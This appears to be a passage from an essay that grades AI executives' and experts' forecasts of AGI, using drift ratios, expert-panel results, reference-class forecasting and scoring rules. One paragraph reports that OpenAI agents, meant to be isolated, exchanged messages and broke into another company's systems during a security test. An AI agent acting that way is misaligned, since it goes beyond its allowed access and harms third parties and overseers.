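Four days after that report, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He pointed out that it no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing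 term. Brockman's answer makes that hard to dispute, since OpenAI got the publicity of an announcement without making a claim anyone could check.

Altman has also talked about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In July 2026 he said it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which implies that it had not yet arrived. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman expected nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, but found it hard to judge how quickly AI would produce them. Neither statement about the singularity can be checked, because nobody has said what would count as one.

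Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, guessed in March 2024 that within five years AI would do well on any test people gave it. On an earnings call in August 2026, 新智元 reports, he said that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks and that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is. The claim came about two and a half years before his deadline, but it covered many tasks rather than every test. Calculators already outperform people at some tasks, so a definition of AGI that requires only many tasks depends on which tasks are counted.

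Masayoshi Son, whose investment company SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, has changed his definition even more. In October 2023 he described AGI as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity. By June 2024 he was describing it as one to ten times as smart as a single person, predicting it by 2030, and reserving the larger multiples for superintelligence. His predicted date moved about three years earlier mostly because he had lowered the standard, not because he had become more optimistic.

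### Dates that move and dates that stay put

A forecast for 2028 is the same forecast next year, with one year less to run. A forecast of "two years from now" that the speaker repeats every year never gets any closer. A simple ratio separates them:

drift = change in the predicted date ÷ time between the two statements

A drift of 0 means that the predicted date did not change, a drift of 1 means that it stayed the same number of years away, and a negative drift means that it moved earlier.

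| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Drift | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 (said April 2024) | End of 2027 (said August 2026) | 0.8 | Now limited to digital work |
| Musk, AI smarter than all humans | 2029 (said April 2024) | 2031 (said July 2026) | 1 | Reworded |
| Amodei, earliest date for powerful AI | January 2026 (said October 2024) | June 2027 (said June 2026) | 0.9 | Unchanged |
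| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | March 2028 (said October 2025) | March 2028 (said September 2026) | 0 | Unchanged |
| Hassabis, even odds of AGI | 2030 (said early 2025) | 2030 (said January 2026) | 0 | Unchanged |
| Altman, AGI | January 2029 (said January 2025) | End of 2026 (said August 2026) | −1.3 | Unclear |
| Huang, AGI | March 2029 (said March 2024) | Already here (said August 2026) | −1 | Loosened |

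Musk's forecast of when AI will surpass all human intelligence is the clearest example of a moving date. He told *The Economist* that it would happen in about five years, according to *Elon Musk* (2026), an account of the interview in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. He had also said five years in April 2024.

Amodei's forecast is more interesting because he has kept the same definition throughout, which makes changes in his dates easy to see. In an October 2024 essay, he named 2026 as a possible early date for powerful AI, and added that the wait might be much longer. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* said it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and presented this as what he had said in the earlier essay. The predicted wait was about the same, but 15 months had passed. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) again predicted a year or two, provided that AI's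 scaling laws held.

Amodei's main reason for expecting powerful AI soon is scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers train them with more computing power. He has been right that the improvement would continue. But scaling laws describe how fast systems improve on the things researchers measure, not how good a system must be to do a scientist's job, so someone can be right about the speed and still wrong about the date. His other reason is that AI now writes much of the code for the next generation of AI, which should speed up progress further.

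A forecaster can reasonably say every year that AGI is a year or two away. If the forecaster thinks that AGI needs one more breakthrough, and that each year has a 40% chance of producing it, the wait until the chance passes 50% is about 1.4 years. If a year passes without the breakthrough, the wait is still 1.4 years. There is a 22% chance (0.6³) that three years will pass without it. Amodei, however, describes smooth progress. If progress is steady but AGI always seems a year or two away, the forecaster has been underestimating how much progress it requires.

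Executives deserve some credit for keeping to a date as it approaches. OpenAI has not changed its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, which The Decoder reported when the company set it. Hassabis has also kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, but that takes less courage, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not AGI arrives by then.

### Amodei's powerful AI, part by part

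Amodei's forecast is the easiest of these to examine because he wrote down what he meant instead of using the term AGI, which he dislikes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists its properties, which can be split into ten parts and compared with what AI could do in late 2026.

| Part of the definition | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
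| Proves unsolved theorems | AI has solved hundreds of open problems | Met |
| Writes difficult software from scratch | AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies, and wrote a new Anthropic product in about a week and a half | Met |
| Writes extremely good novels | No novel by AI has a reputation to match the best human ones | Not met |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Clearly so in parts of mathematics; radiologists and AI researchers still did better in 2026 tests | Partly met |
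| Uses a computer as a remote worker does, better than the best people | It can browse, type and click, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Partly met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help | Partly met |
| Controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | It can send commands to any machine that accepts them, with uneven skill | Partly met |
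| Runs in millions of copies | Probably, judging by the number of users | Met |
| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed | It writes thousands of words a minute | Met, for text |
| Copies work alone or together, as colleagues do | Large groups of agents have cooperated, not always on what people wanted | Partly met |

Four parts are met, five are partly met and one is not met. Some of these marks are debatable. The software mark is generous, because people decided what the new product should do and supervised the work. But working alone has its own row, so lowering the software mark for that reason would count the same weakness twice.

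The number of copies running at once has to be estimated. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. If 300 million people each keep a model busy for five minutes a day, about a million copies are running at any moment (300 million × 5 ÷ 1,440). Usage has grown since then, although many of those copies are of models smaller and cheaper than the best ones.

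The evidence on teamwork comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The coordination was impressive, but Amodei's definition describes copies that collaborate the way human colleagues do, and an employer would not accept this behavior from employees.

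Marcus gives Pulitzer-worthy fiction as an example of what the best human minds can do and AI can't. Literary quality is a matter of taste, so a single well-received novel by an AI could change this assessment.

Across the table, AI generally does best where the work is text or code and somebody can check the result, and worst where it has to work for a long time without help. Most of what an organisation would want from a country of geniuses depends on that kind of long, unassisted work.

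### What would have to happen by early 2027

Amodei's 2024 forecast can't be proved wrong, because he said only that powerful AI "could" come that early. In March 2025, Anthropic went further and told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of April 2027, that forecast will have been wrong.

For Amodei's prediction to count as right, a single system, possibly made up of several models, would need all ten properties. In practice, it would have to do four things that AI systems couldn't do in late 2026. It would have to beat leading specialists on new problems in most of the fields Amodei names, including biology and engineering. It would have to finish projects lasting weeks about as reliably as a good employee, stopping only to ask for clarification. It would have to do ordinary computer work better than the most capable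 people, a higher standard than the one the models failed to meet in Epoch's test. And readers who didn't know who had written its novels would have to rank them with the best.

A lenient judge could ignore the novels, but the weeks of independent work are central to the idea. OpenAI's figures give a rough sense of the remaining gap. If its agents' odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks keep growing as fast as they did between March and October 2026, the agents will complete about 62% of these tasks without help in April 2027, up from 35%. That would be remarkable progress, but these tasks take a person a day at most, and a three-week project has many more points at which an agent can fail. Anthropic's date will therefore probably prove too early, though perhaps not by years.

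Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge but did not say it would be on sale, so a system that existed only inside a laboratory in April would fulfill the prediction. The public might not learn of such a system until later, and the score might then have to change.

### Why AGI claims resist strict scoring

Claims about AGI are hard for anyone but the speaker to check, because "general" covers so many abilities and AI has acquired them very unevenly. If AGI must match people at everything, even one trivial weakness rules it out. If it must match them only at "most" things, the answer depends on who writes the list. In late 2026, AI would qualify as AGI on a list weighted towards mathematics and programming, but not on one weighted towards long projects.

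It can also be unclear which system is being tested. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. 新智元 reports that Nvidia announced a score of 100% using Claude Opus 5, which gets about 30% by itself. Nvidia left the model unchanged but added a memory that persists when the model's context window fills up, and a supervisor program that steps in when the model gets stuck repeating itself. Whether the score belongs to the model or the whole arrangement depends on the definition, and Amodei's definition would include the whole arrangement. François Chollet, who created the test, then objected that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, which is not the same as passing the benchmark.

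Lists of specific tasks work better because they make clear what is in dispute. At the end of 2024 Marcus proposed ten tasks to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, including some that ordinary people can do and some that only exceptional people can. No executive in the table has offered a dated list of this kind, though Amodei's ten properties come closest.

Politics may soon also make these forecasts harder to judge. In the December podcast, Altman said that society would need limits on how fast and how far AI is allowed to improve itself. Amodei told CBS News in September that the pace of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). If governments agree, AGI could arrive later than forecast because people chose to delay it. None of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025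 made an exception for that, so they would still be misses, but they would be much weaker evidence of how well the speaker understood the technology.

### Whether the direction matters more than the date

Amodei's defenders can argue that an error of a year or two matters little. When he wrote his 2024 essay, many people thought the idea of AI solving famous open problems was fantasy, but it happened within two years. Someone who took his date literally in 2024 was much better prepared for 2026 than someone who dismissed it. Amodei similarly argues that Congress can take several years to act, and AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in that time, so a warning delayed until the date is certain will come too late.

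This argument is persuasive for precautions that cost little to take early. A government that sets up a team to test AI models in 2025 loses little if the dangerous models arrive in 2029 rather than 2027. But the direction alone was easy to predict, since hardly anyone in 2024 expected AI to get worse. These forecasts were worth listening to because of the claim that the change was close.

For investors, the date often matters most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document that Anthropic published in October for prospective investors. In his reading, the core of the business plan is AI that improves itself, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. The company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Spread evenly over eight years, the spending would come to $100 billion a year, and the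 cash would last about 16 months without new income. Anthropic's operations did bring in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Still, at that rate of spending, a two-year delay in the revenue expected from powerful AI would cost $200 billion, even if the company was right about where AI was heading.

People who act on these dates often don't see the hedges. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) told its readers, many of whom work in politics and business, about his "strong belief" that it would come "within a year or two", although his "very strong chance" referred to the longer period.

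## How executives compare with other forecasters

Since early 2025, most professional forecasters and AI researchers have made the opposite mistake to the executives, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. In his October 2026 review, Todd compared 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of company leaders, AI researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments).

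Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and in Todd's judgement they were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Todd's rule amounts to a slippage ratio between 1 and 3. It fits Amodei's claim about code, since Anthropic needed ten or eleven months to reach a level he had expected within six. It also fits OpenAI's research intern, which arrived on time. But a range that wide is easy to satisfy, because it covers both a product that arrives on schedule and one that arrives a year late. The rule also works only for recent claims about AI models. By December 2026, Musk had taken 4.5 times as long as he promised for his million robotaxis, and almost none existed.

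### What the expert panel expected

Many of Todd's figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run since June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what the heads of AI laboratories have warned about.

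| Measure | What it tests | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Difficult programming problems | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
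| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Sales at the current yearly rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was on FrontierMath. 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have more or less mastered it by the end of 2030. Todd thought AI would not reach 97% on it until 2030.

He blames part of his error on how he read the scores. A low score on a hard test often grows by multiplying, not by a fixed number of points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% a year and a half later, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32%. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, but by then the first forecast is far too low.

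The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the panel had predicted 14% for the following year. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median expert had expected about two, a difference that one lucky run could partly explain. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems. The problems change from quarter to quarter, so the two scores may come from different sets.

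The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best model could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours. The median expert thought this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours by December, and in October he thought that was on track.

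When superforecasters and experts differ on LEAP questions, the experts usually predict more progress. One exception was eight-hour tasks, which superforecasters expected AI to manage by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The public expects even slower progress than the superforecasters, and predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts that could be compared.

In LEAP's first three surveys, people inside the AI industry did not side with their chief executives. The researchers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is weak evidence against the idea that leaders give early dates because everyone in the industry can see what is coming. It is weak because only 20 of the 76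 industry experts worked at the five leading AI companies on LEAP's list, and few of those would have known as much as a chief executive.

### Researchers and the unsolved problem

AI researchers made their largest error in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences were asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though the result has not yet been formally validated.

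The researchers' median forecast was about 29 years. If the solution holds up, AI took 21 months, a slippage ratio of about 0.06. A median forecast is weaker than a promise because it gives even odds that the event will come sooner. But if the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 29 years implies only about a 4% chance of success within the first 21 months. Todd, who put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, was also far off. LEAP's experts were bolder, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

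The December 2024 survey was the fourth in a series led by Katja Grace, whose *FAQ* for AI Impacts lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the first two rounds against events and got very different results for each. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or beating the best players at a video game. Six of the milestones he could judge came earlier than the median date and six came later, which is about what a well-calibrated group should achieve.

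In the 2022 round, researchers answered the same questions, and their forecasts were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected, and none arrived on time or late. A few had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey, although the researchers had predicted that these would take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the year is. If the thing happens in 2022, an answer of "about six years" looks brilliant if given in 2016 and foolish if given in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, a drift of 0.5 years per year. The researchers thus had a milder form of the same habit as Musk and Amodei, whose forecasts of advanced AI drifted by 0.8 to 1.

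The researchers also expected some milestones too early. In 2016 their median date for a machine that folds laundry as well as the best humans was 2021. No such machine existed by 2022, when they moved the date to 2027. They also expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020. That was the only milestone in the 2016 survey that came later than the date by which they had been 90% sure it would. Folding laundry is more like driving than mathematics, because the machine has to handle objects that are never quite the same twice.

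### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

A few groups outside the companies expected progress nearly as fast as the executives did, and their forecasts were among the most accurate. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI automates all programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

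Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of their own scenario with what happened. They gave each measurable prediction a multiplier for the pace of progress, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

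Combining the multipliers by category gave a pace of about 65% of what was predicted. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data raised this to about 75%. The multiplier is the inverse of the slippage ratio, since something that happens at half the predicted pace takes twice as long. The two figures correspond to slippage ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3, which are within Todd's range for company leaders and towards its better end.

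The 65% depends on some debatable choices. If every prediction counts equally, regardless of category, the average pace in the first grading was already 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought equal weighting was a worse guide. Their score for METR's time horizon also depends on which version of their forecast they use. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph they first published, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as their model should have shown.

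At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which in their model delays those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Todd also points out that the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later, so some lateness was to be expected.

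Epoch AI analysed a larger group, the 421 people who answered a survey about 2025 from the publication AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts | 1.1 | 1.13 |
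| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, while Todd, answering in August 2025, thought AI would still be at 32% a year later. Their least accurate forecast was for Cybench, partly because some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the rest, so a belief in early AGI does not explain the group's accuracy.

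They did less well outside the benchmarks. Although they were some of the most enthusiastic AI forecasters, they underestimated how much OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning by the end of 2025. They expected $16 billion a year, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

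The State of AI Report's yearly predictions cover a wider range of subjects, and about half came true on time. With half credit for partial hits, the 2018 to 2024 editions scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores are based on only four predictions each. The report repeatedly picked the right trend but the wrong company, as Ford's investors did with driverless cars. It has also been too pessimistic, wrongly predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

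### Whether the comparison is fair to both sides

Company leaders never took LEAP's survey, so nobody has compared their forecasts with the panel's on the same questions. Leaders choose what to predict and when, while panel members answer the questions they are given, including ones they have barely thought about. If LEAP had included a question about when AI would write 90% of code, some of its experts might have been much more accurate than Amodei, as Krishna was for six months.

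The 18-month window also favours the leaders. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and a year later nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed again, the cautious forecasters would have looked more accurate. Their underestimates on mathematics, programming and revenue all came partly from the same uncertainty about the trend, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors.

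The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 settled questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants had underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters had underestimated them most. Together with the poor forecasts in the 2022 survey of researchers, these results make four years of underestimates. In earlier years, researchers did better than executives. Researchers' forecasts were about right in 2016, when Ford and Lyft promised driverless cars for 2021.

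Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company leaders' hype, so his finding that those leaders were nearly right also vindicates him. But he reports his own misses, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which has no comparable stake, found the same underestimates in its own panel.

Benchmarks measure capability, while the worst promises about cancer care and cars concerned deployment. But LEAP also has a few measures of deployment, and AI exceeded the forecasts on those too. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue is stronger evidence, because it shows that customers spend $100 billion a year on AI. Forecasters therefore also underestimated how quickly people adopt software that is already on sale.

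Most forecasters thought AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. The surprise over AI revenue is compatible with this, since $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the size of the American economy. On jobs, ordinary experts have so far been a better guide than the executives who made the most dramatic predictions. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% that past trends suggest. Amodei has said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. It is too early to judge either forecast.

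AI is now a third source of forecasts. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he doubted they were the right tool. A year later, his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) described them as close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own test.

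Expert surveys are also easy to misread. The first LEAP report covered a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outdoes every software engineer. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario came closest to reality. They predicted 23%, which the report wrongly described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of victory. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

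Executives and the panel disagree most about AGI. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under LEAP's strict definition, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. Altman defines AGI as a system that does what very skilled people in important jobs do. That is easier to meet, so some of the gap between his date and the panel's comes from the different definitions. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" is about as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, but he expects it roughly two decades sooner than the panel does.

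## How far to discount an executive's date

Amodei's date for powerful AI and the expert panel's date for AGI are about twenty years apart. Anyone planning around such a date needs a way to use the record of earlier promises to calculate how far to discount it. The best-tested method comes from people who forecast the cost of railways and bridges.

### Judging a date by similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert admitted that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. Even against the longest guess, the slippage ratio was 3.2 (96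 months ÷ 30).

Flyvbjerg (2006) uses this story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* to explain reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a set of similar past projects (the reference class), works out how their outcomes varied, and places the new project within that range without considering the details of its plan.

Flyvbjerg's own evidence comes from transport. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and transport cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He blames optimism, where planners fool themselves, and strategic misrepresentation, where they mislead others to win approval and money. If bad data were the cause, he argues, projects would come in under budget about as often as over it, and forecasters would have improved with practice. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an executive's date reflects optimism or misrepresentation, but they don't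 need to with this method, because it starts from what happened to earlier promises.

The correction also depends on how much risk someone can accept. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a rail line with an estimated cost of £4 billion. Investors should add 40%, or £1.6 billion, if they can accept an even chance of overspending, and 68%, or £2.7 billion, if they will accept only a 10% chance. There is no single correct discount for a date either, because a company that would go bankrupt if AI came late needs a larger allowance than one that would merely be disappointed.

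### Counting the promises that never came true

Averaging the slippage ratios of past promises is an unreliable way to build a reference class for AI, because an unmet promise has only a minimum ratio. For Musk's million robotaxis, that minimum is 4.5 so far. The final ratio could be 6 or 20, or the fleet might never exist.

Seven promises of cars that drive themselves show how much this matters.

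| Promise | Stated horizon | Time taken or elapsed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: people can experience the cars | 60 months | 97 months | 1.6 |
| Tesla: unsupervised rides in Austin | 5 months | 12 months | 2.4 |
| Nissan: several self-driving models | 88 months | 159 months, unmet | At least 1.8 |
| Lyft: most rides in autonomous cars | 60 months | 122 months, unmet | At least 2 |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | 20 months | 91 months, unmet | At least 4.5 |
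| Ford: a high-volume driverless vehicle | 64 months | Ford gave up | Never |
| GM: robotaxis at scale | 25 months | GM gave up | Never |

A fair estimate of the delay includes unmet promises, counting each for as long as its status is known. Brin's promise took 1.6 times as long as promised to come true, which left six of the seven unmet. Nissan's and Lyft's are also unmet but have not yet reached 2.4 times their promised time, so they drop out before that point. Of the remaining four, Tesla's Austin service came true at 2.4 and the other three did not. The share still unmet at 2.4 is therefore 6/7 × 3/4, or 64%. Averaging only the two fulfilled promises would suggest that driverless cars take twice as long as promised, which is too low because it ignores the five unmet promises.

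By this estimate, only 36% of such promises come true within 2.4 times the stated horizon, though the average suggested that was plenty of time. The median is above 2.4, but the data are insufficient to determine its exact value. Statisticians use this method, called a Kaplan–Meier estimate, in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends.

The curriculum expert's answer of "seven to ten years" is misleading in the same way, because it describes only the teams that finished. Since 40% of teams gave up, half of all teams equals five-sixths of those that eventually finished. It probably took close to ten years for that many to finish.

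MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), a satirical website, gives Musk an "Elon Time" multiplier of 2, which covers the 14 predictions it lists as having come true late. The multiplier excludes the 46 predictions that failed outright, which make up 63% of the 73 the site has settled.

The choice of horizon also affects the ratio, especially for short promises. Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code has a ratio of about 1.8 if his horizon was six months, the end of his range. Redwood Research took his most likely time to be about four and a half months and expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months, which gives a ratio of 2 to 3.3. The end of the range is the right horizon for judging whether he kept his promise, but the middle is better for estimating how much to extend his next one.

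### When "next year" tells a listener nothing

A ratio describes how late a group of promises was. It doesn't show how much to learn from hearing one more. For that there is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form reads:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of hearing it if the product is near ÷ chance of hearing it if the product is not near)

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a driverless car will go on sale next year. The maker's chief executive says "next year" every year, whatever the state of the product. The investor would hear this whether or not the car was going to go on sale, so the estimate stays at 10%.

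A second chief executive says "next year" in 80% of the years when the product is near and 20% of the years when it isn't. Her statement multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9, so the investor should now see a 31% chance that the product is near. The two executives may have used the same words and tone, and the estimates differ only because of what each would have said if the product weren't near.

Musk closely resembles the first executive. In each of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, he gave a date for driverless Teslas no later than the end of the following year, and Tesla missed all ten. If he gives such a date in at least nine out of ten years when the cars aren't close, hearing one multiplies the odds by at most 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9), even if he would certainly give one in the right year. That raises the investor's estimate from 10% to at most 11%.

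He has shown the same habit with other products. Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk’s late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) lists his dates for the new Roadster sports car. In 2017 he said it was due in 2020, in 2021 he said 2023, and in 2024 he said 2025.

A speaker like this is more informative when he departs from the habit. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that when Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars by mid-2027, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, described owners adding their cars to Tesla's own taxi fleet, an arrangement that works only in the areas the fleet already serves. Suppose Tesla would narrow its promise like this 60% of the time if a car that drives its owner anywhere were far off, and 20% of the time if it were near. The investor's 10% then falls below 4%. Those percentages are guesses, but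 the direction is hard to dispute, since a company rarely offers less than it thinks it can deliver.

Some forecasters do adjust their dates to the evidence. Luu scored well-known futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The engineer Steve Yegge, whom Luu chose from memory as someone with a better record, scored 50%. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and tended to learn from their mistakes, while the poor ones hardly ever examined theirs. Among the AI leaders, OpenAI has not moved its March 2028 date for an automated researcher and met an earlier goal on time, so its dates deserve more weight than Musk's, though one success is too few to say how much more.

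### The price of confidence

When a speaker gives a probability, a logarithmic score measures how much a miss should count against them. The penalty, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened.

| Chance given | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 65% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 |

Redwood Research read Amodei's claim about code as a 65% forecast, which gives him a log-score penalty of 1.5 bits for the miss. A 20% forecast would have received a penalty of only 0.3 bits, 1.2 bits less than his. That fits Redwood's guess that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over 1 bit.

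The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a missed 99% forecast is about four times that for a missed 50% forecast on the Brier score, and 6.6 times on the logarithmic score. A missed 100% forecast gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, so that score is no use for judging executives who say flatly that something "will" happen.

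Bits also measure how much a result should change a listener's opinion of the speaker. Suppose an investor is unsure whether Musk's "99% confident" forecasts come true 99% of the time or only half the time. A failure is 50 times as likely if the true rate is 50% as it is if the rate is 99% (50% ÷ 1%). A success is only about twice as likely if the rate is 99% as it is if the rate is 50%, so Musk would need six successes to offset one failure.

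### Musk's forecast for 2027

Musk's 99% forecast for 2027 is about what Tesla's software can do "everywhere on Earth", not where regulators will allow it. Ehsan points out that this is Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is one starting point. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). None of Musk's ten yearly promises came true, so the chance for the next is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%.

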